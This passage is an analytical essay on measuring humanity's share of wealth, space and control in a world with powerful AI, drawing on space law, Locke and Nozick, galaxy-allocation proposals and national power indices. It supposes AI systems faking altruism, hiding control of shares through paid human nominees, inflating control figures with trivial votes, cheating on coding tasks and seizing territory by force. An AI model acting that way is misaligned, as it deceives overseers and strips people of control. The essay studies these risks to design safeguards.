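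*Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (Dinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation asserting America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law. The claim needn't conflict with the Outer Space Treaty, because a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it has registered and their crews. It would conflict if the United States treated the ground under a settlement as American territory. One country's proclamation can't change the treaty, but it may show how that country intends to interpret it.

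Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests promoting an interpretation of the treaty under which grabbing space resources is clearly illegal. The treaty may not survive once those resources become valuable, so people could instead work out a better system in advance.

The law is even less clear about AI. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report on regulating AI in space, starts from the Outer Space Treaty and the convention on liability for damage, both over 50 years old. Under these rules, whoever owned a probe on Earth still owns it in space, so an AI on board doesn't own the probe. But the 2015 US law gives mining rights to American companies as well as individuals. An AI that managed such a company could decide what to do with an entire asteroid, while the human shareholders kept legal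 ownership of the metal.

Probes that copy themselves raise a further problem, because the treaty protects ownership of objects built on a celestial body but doesn't settle who owned the rock they were made from. If a probe's thousandth-generation descendant built a factory near another star, it would also be hard to say which government should supervise it.

### Leaving enough for others

The philosopher John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people can come to own land by working on it, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick later asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

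Nozick also explained why Locke's condition is hard to meet when the total is limited. Suppose ten people want land and there are nine plots. Whoever takes the ninth plot leaves the tenth person with nothing, so that claim is invalid. But then whoever took the eighth plot left others with no land they could validly claim, so that claim is invalid too. The same reasoning invalidates every earlier claim, back to the first. Since people can reach only a finite number of galaxies, a strict reading of Locke could rule out every claim to them. One way to avoid this is to let each claimant take an equal part, but if AI copies count as claimants, people's share is again 9%.

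Nozick preferred a weaker condition, which allows a claim if it leaves nobody worse off, even if others have nothing left to claim. This requires a baseline for "worse off", which is hard to choose. Nozick used something like a world in which the resource stays unowned and anyone may use it, though he acknowledged that the choice needed more work.

In the earlier example, people own 99 units, an AI owns 1 and 9,900 are unclaimed. If the AI claims all 9,900 and pays people 50 as compensation, they have 149 units, or 1.5% of the total. If people could have extracted only 40 units from the 9,900 had those stayed unowned, the AI's claim leaves them better off, so it meets Nozick's condition. G. A. Cohen objected that this comparison ignores other possibilities, such as someone else claiming the resource first or everyone owning it jointly. If people could otherwise have claimed half of the 9,900,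 they would have had 5,049 units, so the AI's claim leaves them 4,900 units worse off.

Nozick's condition therefore protects the amount people have, but not their share. It could still limit an AI's claims later. Nozick held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, and that the same applies to someone whose water hole is the only one that hasn't dried up. An AI that owned the last stars still burning would be in a similar position to that owner.

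### Tickets to the universe

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) contains one of the most detailed proposals for dividing space. In its scenario, which the project recommends but doesn't predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, until 2040. Its epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe what happens next. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team left this material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange.

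In the epilogue, everyone gets a ticket worth on average about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies on Ord's estimate. People can sell their tickets for assets on Earth, so the rich can buy more galaxies. The supplement discusses making people wait before they sell, and also handing out 10% of the resources now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. If the delays kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would arrive after ten billion years. By then, the expansion of the universe would have carried many galaxies out of reach, unless probes had already settled them for their future owners.

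Another part of the plan reserves 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. This has no effect on humanity's share if only people are eligible. If AIs were also eligible and were good enough at appearing altruistic to win the whole 10%, humanity's share would be 90%.

If only people received tickets, humanity's share would start at 100%. Sales to AIs would reduce it, but sales between people wouldn't. One commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* doubts that many people would sell, or that the world has enough money to buy most of the tickets. If each ticket cost $1 million and all the wealth in the world were $500 trillion, that wealth would buy 500 million tickets, or 5% of the ten billion. People also might not need the money, since in Astral Codex Ten's description of the scenario, everyone receives a dividend worth $1.6 million a year by 2035.

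This is a good reason to expect few sales at first. But if AIs could own property and their wealth doubled every year, they could pay about a thousand times as much after a decade. Many people might then sell two galaxies they would never visit.

A July 2026 reply to the plan proposed banning people from selling their share, using it as collateral, or leasing it out for a thousand years. Most countries already ban people from selling their organs, and the United States bans them from transferring their Social Security benefits. The reply compares tradable tickets to the vouchers that Russians received when the state sold its companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group soon controlled much of the economy.

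One objection to the ban on sales is that it would prevent trades that both sides want. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that markets will still allocate goods efficiently and encourage innovation in the far future, including in space. The choice depends partly on the aim, because a ban is better at keeping humanity's share of title at 100%, while free trade may make individual people better off. The ban would also be hard to enforce if owners could hire AIs to run their galaxies, because a thousand-year management contract might work much like a lease.

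The same reply suggests another way to divide space in stages. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and later competitions or civic processes would allocate each further shell of 1,000 light years. The first region makes up only about two parts in 10^22 of the volume within reach, and there would be more than 16 million shells, so humanity's share would depend almost entirely on the later rounds and on whether AIs could take part in them. The reply accepts that the rules would need some adjustment to stay fair, because anyone who used their first allocation to make themselves more capable would have an advantage in the next round.

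### Preparing for an announced division

An announced division can change people's behaviour long before it happens. The supplement to *AI 2040* warns that if people expect bargaining power to determine their share of the future, they will compete for that power while AI is advancing fastest, when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks. The July reply argues that tradable tickets create the same problem. If the rich can buy galaxies, everyone has a reason to get rich before the division, even by taking reckless risks or opposing safety measures that would delay their profits.

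Rushing to claim space can reduce humanity's total share even if the rule divides space only among people. Suppose ten AI companies each expect to get a tenth of the universe. Any one of them can double its share by rushing, but this adds a 5% risk that an unaligned AI takes everything. If only one company rushes, it has a 95% chance of getting 20% of the universe, or 19% on average, so rushing looks worthwhile. If all ten rush, their advantages cancel out, and each can again expect only a tenth as long as people keep control. The chance of people keeping control is now 0.95^10, or about 60%. Each company's expected share has fallen from 10% to 6%, and humanity's from 100% to 60%.

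If the companies knew that their owners would get the same number of galaxies whatever they did, rushing would add risk without increasing the owners' share. They might still rush for other reasons, such as making money to spend on Earth.

A rule that gives space to whoever arrives first would encourage people to build probes early, and a rule that divides it by head count would encourage them to make copies. A government could discourage copying by using population records from before it announced the rule. Earlier records would also work for a rule based on wealth, but not for first arrival, because no record exists of who would have reached a galaxy first.

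### Whether a stronger power would respect the claims

All these rules assume that someone will enforce them. One sceptical essay about owning galaxies argues that property always rests on force, so a superintelligent AI would have no reason to respect entries in a human database. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish were stronger and took it. The essay also suggests, as Mowshowitz does, that AIs might respect each other's property but not people's. Even an AI that followed human property law could probably persuade people to sign everything away.

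The essay adds that even an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a similar possibility, in which benevolent AIs quickly even out people's wealth. This would matter a great deal to shareholders but wouldn't change humanity's total share.

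One reply is that AIs may be aligned in a more ordinary way. Companies already train their models to follow written rules, including rules about obeying the law. If that kept working as AI became more powerful, existing institutions might survive because nobody had the time or authority to replace them. Critics answer that today's models sometimes cheat on programming tasks despite their rules, so a far more capable model might break its rules when it mattered.

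In another reply, a commenter imagines that a small group controls the first superintelligence and can't agree on what to do with the universe. They divide it into slices and build a new generation of AIs, each of which obeys one person within that person's slice and leaves the others alone. The claims would hold because the AIs wanted to uphold them. The commenter doesn't expect this to happen but puts the chance above 1%. Humanity's share would be 100%, although almost everyone might own nothing.

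A third reply comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on why animals respect each other's territory. Suppose two animals compete for something worth 10, and the loser of a fight loses 30. If owners always fight and newcomers always back down, nobody gets hurt, and an animal that is the owner half the time gets 5 on average. An animal that always fights gets 10 when it is the owner. As a newcomer, it has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 30, which averages −10, so overall it gets 0, less than an animal that respects ownership.

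But this assumes both sides are equally strong. An AI that was certain to defeat people would get 10 every time it attacked. It would have a reason to hold back only if, as Assadi argues, robbing people put its own property at risk.

The space governance supplement suggests building enforcement into settlement. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea, which is named after Nozick's term for a state that only protects people's rights and enforces contracts. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so punishment would come too late. Every probe that left the solar system would instead carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, that remained stronger than anyone in the new colony. The AI would stop the colony from seizing other people's resources and let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it.

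People could then own every galaxy while the nightwatchmen held all the force. Forethought proposes letting legitimate authorities, such as a vote of everyone, update the nightwatchmen's rules. People would still control a nightwatchman that accepted the updates, but a new rule would take about 2.5 million years to travel from Earth to the Andromeda galaxy.

People could also lose everything through a flaw in the nightwatchmen's design. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets the nightwatchmen take over the places they guard. If every nightwatchman has the same design, there is a 1% chance that people lose the whole universe. If there are 100 independent designs, each used to guard 1% of the universe, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 63%, but people lose only 1% of the universe for each flawed design. The expected loss is the same. Variety is safer if a flaw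 affects only the region it occurs in, but much more dangerous if a single rogue colony could destroy everything.

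## One future measured in several ways

If people owned every galaxy while nightwatchmen held all the force, humanity's share would be 100% by ownership and perhaps zero by coercive power. The measures can also conflict in less extreme futures. The two invented examples below both begin in a world where people own everything and no AI has aims of its own.

In the property future, people own 95% of all wealth and cast every vote. But AI facilities use 60% of the energy, and AI systems with their own aims take 70% of newly settled resources. If the public's preferences reversed, only one in ten major decisions would change.

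In the veto future, people own 10% of the wealth, energy and compute, but no major decision takes effect without their consent. Reversing their wishes would change eight in ten major decisions. The other two concern things people want but AIs never propose.

The table depends on a few more assumptions. In the property future, people also own 95% of the chips. In the veto future, AIs need people's consent to settle space, and the two sides agree to split it equally. Newly settled space is far larger than anything on Earth, and both sides have logarithmic utility, so the weight of human values matches people's part of that space. People count as keeping their share on a measure if they still have at least nine tenths of what they started with.

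| Measure (all figures invented) | Start | Property future | Veto future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market wealth | 100% | 95%, kept | 10%, lost |
| Title to compute | 100% | 95%, kept | 10%, lost |
| Energy used outside AI facilities | 100% | 40%, lost | 10%, lost |
| Formal power to block decisions | 100% | 100%, kept | 100%, kept |
| Shapley–Shubik voting power | 100% | 100%, kept | 50%, lost |
| Major decisions that depend on people's wishes | 50% | 10%, lost | 80%, kept |
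| Newly settled resources, all credited to people at the start | 100% | 30%, lost | 50%, lost |
| Weight of human values | 100% | 30%, lost | 50%, lost |

People keep their share on four of the eight measures in the property future and on two in the veto future. But these counts are a poor way to compare the two futures, because some measures overlap. Chips are part of wealth, the last two rows are the same number under these assumptions, and two rows describe formal political power. If we drop compute, voting power and the weight of human values, people keep their share on two of the remaining five measures in each future.

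### Where the disagreements come from

In the property future, people own 95% of the chips while AI facilities use 60% of the energy. Both are possible because people own most of those facilities. If the AIs inside do what their owners want, people direct nearly all the energy, and the loss in the energy row isn't real. If the AIs pursue their own aims, people own the chips but don't control them. The difference between ownership and control also explains why people can own so much while making few of the decisions, and why the opposite is true in the veto future.

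People's share of wealth also differs from their share of newly settled resources because wealth is a stock built up over a long time, and settlement adds to it. Suppose people own 95 units and AIs own 5, and settlers then add 100 units of equal value, of which people get 30. People's share of wealth falls from 95% to 62.5%. If settlement continues in the same way, their share falls to 36.5% once settlers have added 900 units in total, and it keeps approaching 30%. The 30% is therefore a better forecast of people's later share than the 95% they own at the moment.

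Price changes could also alter the wealth row without anyone buying or selling. Suppose people's $95 consists of $60 of city land and $35 of other property, and AIs own $5 of mining robots. If space mining makes the robots ten times as valuable while city land loses half its value, people's property is worth $65 and the AIs' robots are worth $50. Humanity's share of wealth drops from 95% to 57%.

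The veto future depends on a threshold. Suppose the law gives a veto to any group with at least 10% of the world's compute. If people's share slips from 10% to 9.9%, they lose their veto, and their control might fall from eight decisions in ten to none. A table made the day before would show them in a strong position. The definition of "kept" also has a threshold. If it were 96% of the starting figure instead of 90%, people in the property future would count as having lost their share of wealth.

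The choice of total matters most for space. If settlers have reached only 1,000 of the 20 billion accessible galaxies, AIs in the property future have 700 of those 1,000, or about four parts in 100 million of all accessible galaxies. People have the other 300, up from none. The table shows a loss for people because it counts all unclaimed space as theirs at the start. If it listed unclaimed space separately, it would show a gain.

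The choice of starting date can also hide a loss. If people in the veto future lost 90% of their wealth before a treaty gave them the veto, a measurement that starts the day after the treaty would show no loss.

Agreeing on prices, totals and dates would therefore remove some of these conflicts, but not the one between holding 95% of wealth and controlling one decision in ten, because both figures can be correct.

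### Combining the measures

A combined index gives each measure a weight and adds up the results. Let *w* be the weight on wealth and 1 − *w* the weight on control. The two futures then score

Property future: 0.95*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*)

Veto future: 0.10*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*)

The scores are equal when *w* is 0.7/1.55, or about 45%. With 40% of the weight on wealth, the veto future is ahead by 52% to 44%. With equal weights, the property future is ahead by 52.5% to 45%. Anyone who already prefers one of these futures can therefore choose a reasonable-looking weight that puts it first.

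Equal weights can favor either future, depending on how wealth and control are scaled. People started with 100% of the wealth and 50% of the control. If we divide each figure by its starting value, the property future has 95% of its original wealth and 20% of its original control, while the veto future has 10% and 160%. With equal weights, the veto future now scores higher, at 85% to 57.5%. The property future scores higher only if wealth gets more than 62% of the weight.

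Multiplying the measures instead of adding them avoids this problem because, as in Nash bargaining, the ranking no longer depends on the scale of each measure. With equal weights, the combined score is the square root of wealth times control, which is 31% for the property future and 28% for the veto future. Multiplying also makes it harder for a high figure to compensate for a very low one. But someone still has to choose the weights, and the ranking reverses once wealth gets less than about 48% of the weight.

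Adding measures also changes the weights, but less visibly. An equal-weight average of wealth, compute and control puts two thirds of the weight on ownership, because wealth and compute both measure it, and the property future scores higher, by 67% to 33%. In an equal-weight average of wealth, control, newly settled resources and the weight of human values, the veto future scores higher, by 47.5% to 41%.

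### How researchers rank China and the United States

Political scientists have faced the same problem in measuring the power of countries. The best-known index is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which J. David Singer created in 1963. It uses six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2022, explains that a country's score is the average of its shares of the world total for each quantity.

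In 2007, China scored 19.9% and the United States 14.2%. China's size raises its score because population counts directly, city dwellers count a second time, and a large country can also have a large army.

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence, which it says isn't identical to material capabilities. It also warns that comparing countries relies on the "sometimes questionable assumption" that equal amounts contribute equally. The equal-prospects test applies here too, because a soldier with a rifle and one who flies a fighter jet each count as one, although they can do very different things.

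The index also leaves out political institutions and geography. Its designers wanted to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, not to build the best predictor of who would win a war. They needed quantities that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as in recent times, which helps explain why the index includes steel but not computer chips. An index of humanity's share with a very early baseline would have a similar problem, because the resources that matter most may not have existed then.

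One wrong number can badly distort even a careful average. According to the Correlates of War Project, an earlier version of the data gave Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. Correcting the typo cut Russia's overall score from 0.11 to 0.05.

In a 2018 article, *The Power of Nations*, Michael Beckley proposed a different measure, the resources a country has left after feeding, governing and protecting its own people. Beckley argues that gross totals exaggerate the power of populous countries, because these needs use up much of what they produce. Few countries publish the net figure, so Beckley approximates it by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person.

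Suppose one country has 400 million people who each produce $10,000 a year, and another has 100 million who each produce $40,000. Each has a GDP of $4 trillion. The larger country scores higher on both of CINC's population measures, but the smaller one scores four times as high on Beckley's measure.

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would need about twice the GDP to match the American score on Beckley's measure. At market exchange rates, China's GDP is still smaller than America's. Adjusting for China's lower prices makes it larger, but nowhere near twice as large. The United States is therefore ahead on Beckley's measure, although China had overtaken it on CINC by 2007.

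Beckley's formula also has weights, since multiplying GDP by GDP per person gives the two equal importance. If GDP per person had half the weight of GDP, China would need only about 1.6 times America's GDP to match it. In *Correspondence*, Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) debate how to measure power in international relations. In *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022) find that China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. Depending on the measure, China has already overtaken the United States, will probably do so in about 15 years, or must first reach twice America's GDP.

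Some indices state their weights. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability* (2026) gives economic capability 17.5% of the weight in the institute's power index. A country that lost all its economic capability but kept its other scores would therefore lose at most 17.5 points out of 100, which may be far too few if its army and diplomacy depend on its economy.

Beckley's idea of subtracting costs could be useful for measuring humanity's share. Suppose people and AIs each have an income of $50. People need $40 for food, housing and medicine, and the AIs need $5 for repairs, which leaves people $10 to use as they choose and the AIs $45. Humanity's share of income is 50%, but its share of what is left is only 18%. The second share is a better forecast of who will acquire more, though it treats keeping people alive as a cost, which is a strange way to judge whether the future is going well.

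### An index of power over AI

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a way to track power among the groups that develop, regulate and use AI. They suggest starting with technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. They treat power as something one group has over another, so they would assess each group's power over each of the others separately.

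Each assessment has several parts. A group's bases are the resources it could use, such as money or data, and its means are the ways it uses them. The scope is the set of the other group's actions that it can affect, and the degree is how much it changes the probability of those actions. The assessment would also include what one group gives up to exert influence and what the other gives up to comply.

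These separate measures describe the two invented futures better than a single score does. In the property future, people have enormous bases of power over AIs but a small degree of influence over major decisions. In the veto future, their bases are small, but they have one effective means and a much larger degree of influence. An official who read the first description would ask why people who own so much have so little influence, but one who saw only an average of 52.5% wouldn't know to ask.

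So far the proposal is a framework without data. Kim and colleagues recommend questioning experts anonymously in repeated rounds and showing them a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. The experts would choose the indicators and decide how far the different parts can be compared. This method should make it harder for a famous professor or a large company to dominate the discussion, but it can only draw on evidence the experts already have.

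The index would need to add AI systems as a fifth group before it could measure humanity's share. The four suggested groups all consist of people and their institutions, and AI systems appear only as something they build or use. Adding the fifth group would raise the number of one-way relationships from 12 to 20 and, with six parts to each assessment, the number of entries from 72 to 120. The eight entries for the degree of influence between AI systems and the other groups would probably be the most informative and the hardest to estimate.

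### Choosing, combining or investigating

One way to deal with conflicting measures is to choose among them according to what the figure is for. Someone who wants to know who could build the next thousand data centres should look at wealth, compute and access to energy, but to find out whether people could stop a dangerous project, they should look at control.

Stead and Hobbs take this approach to extreme concentrations of power. They define power as the ability to secure outcomes an actor favours, even against resistance. Because they are concerned with lasting disasters, they ask whether a small group has disempowered most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. By that test, losing nine decisions in ten matters less than whether people in the property future could use their wealth to win those decisions back. The loss may be temporary if they could replace the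 AIs that run their companies, but if every attempt fails, owning 95% of the wealth does little to restore their power.

The drawback is that people can choose a purpose to get the answer they want. An AI company could say that its purpose was to track prosperity, report that people own 95% of all wealth, and leave other measures to others. The risk is smaller if an outside body sets the purpose before anyone knows the figures.

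A stricter approach would require people to keep their share on every measure, and both invented futures fail it. It protects well against a loss that only one measure would detect, but it also rules out changes that people may welcome. A future would fail if an AI earned a fifth of the world's computing power by inventing vaccines, or if a treaty gave AIs a quarter of newly settled space in exchange for peace.

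A requirement that covered many measures would also cause false alarms. If each of eight measures had an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a loss in any year, at least one would do so about a third of the time. Investigating every alarm would keep officials busy, and if they learned to ignore the alarms, they would be worse off than if they had watched fewer measures. It would be more practical to require only a few measures that don't overlap.

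Disagreements between the measures can also serve as warnings. If people own 95% of existing wealth but get only 30% of new wealth, that gap between stocks and flows is an early sign that their share will fall. A gap between title and control is a reason to test whether owners can still give orders. A gap caused only by price changes may be harmless, and statisticians can check for this by valuing both years at the same prices.

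Agreement between the measures doesn't guarantee safety. They would agree perfectly if people had 10% of the wealth, 10% of the energy and control over one decision in ten. Some gaps between measures also have nothing to do with AI. Small shareholders, for example, owned part of a company without having much control over it long before AI existed. It is most sensible to use disagreements to decide what to investigate, and to also set minimum levels for the few measures that matter most for a stated purpose.

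### When a share becomes a target

If a government adopted one of these measures as a target, companies, officials and perhaps AIs would have a reason to improve the figure by any means available. Malaysia shows how this can happen with a group's share of ownership. Its New Economic Policy of 1971 had several aims for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples). According to ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, the target of 30% Bumiputera ownership of company shares overshadowed the others from the mid-1970s. This allowed quick gains and political patronage to prevail over the slower work of building competitive businesses.

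People disagreed about whether Malaysia had met the target. In the mid-2000s, the official figure was 18.9%, while a study by the think tank Asli estimated 45%. According to Lim Kit Siang's blog (2010), Asli used shares' market value, whereas the government used their par value, the nominal amount a company assigns to a share when issuing it. Asli also counted part of the shares in government-linked companies. That part was 70%, according to a reader's letter in Malaysiakini, which also says the government left these companies out.

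Prices may not have contributed to the gap, though they seem the obvious cause. According to another letter to Malaysiakini, using market value without the government-linked companies would have given less than 18.9%. If so, the whole gap came from deciding whose holdings counted as Bumiputera, the same kind of decision that arises when people own a company and an AI runs it.

Later figures show how much the total matters. In 2019, Bumiputera owned 17.2% of shares, other Malaysians 25% and foreign investors 45.5%, according to The Rakyat Post's *TLDR*. Nominees held the remaining 12.3% on behalf of others. If we exclude foreign investors, the Bumiputera share rises to 32%, and the country has passed its target. If we include them but assume that every nominee acts for a Bumiputera owner, the share is 29.5%, just short of the target.

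Nominees would also be an easy way around a rule that people must own 95% of all companies. An AI could pay someone $1,000 a year to be listed as a shareholder and vote as instructed. The share register would show a human owner, and only someone who checked the payments and votes would find out that the AI controlled the shares.

A composite index can be a target too. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business. An investigation found that the bank's leaders had pressured staff to change China's data while the bank was seeking more capital and expected China to play a key role. Business Standard's *IMF chief lobbied to improve China's biz ranking, says World Bank* reports that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. The investigation named Kristalina Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund,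 who disagreed with its findings.

The bank also found irregularities in the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and it ended the report in 2021. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* (2021) notes that the 2020 edition had named Saudi Arabia the top improver despite signs of sharp repression. A country can improve its business rules while repressing its people, so the ranking would not have reflected the repression even if nobody had altered any data.

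Control depends on what would happen if people wanted something else, but any measure of it also depends on which decisions someone chooses to count. In the property future, people's wishes affect one major decision in ten. Suppose the government sets a target of 80%, and AIs respond by holding public votes on 40 new questions, such as the design of banknotes and the names of space stations, and obeying every result. If officials accept these as major decisions, people control 41 out of 50, or 82%, but they still have no say in the original nine. Officials could prevent this by fixing the list in advance, but AIs would then be free to ignore people's wishes on anything that wasn't on it.
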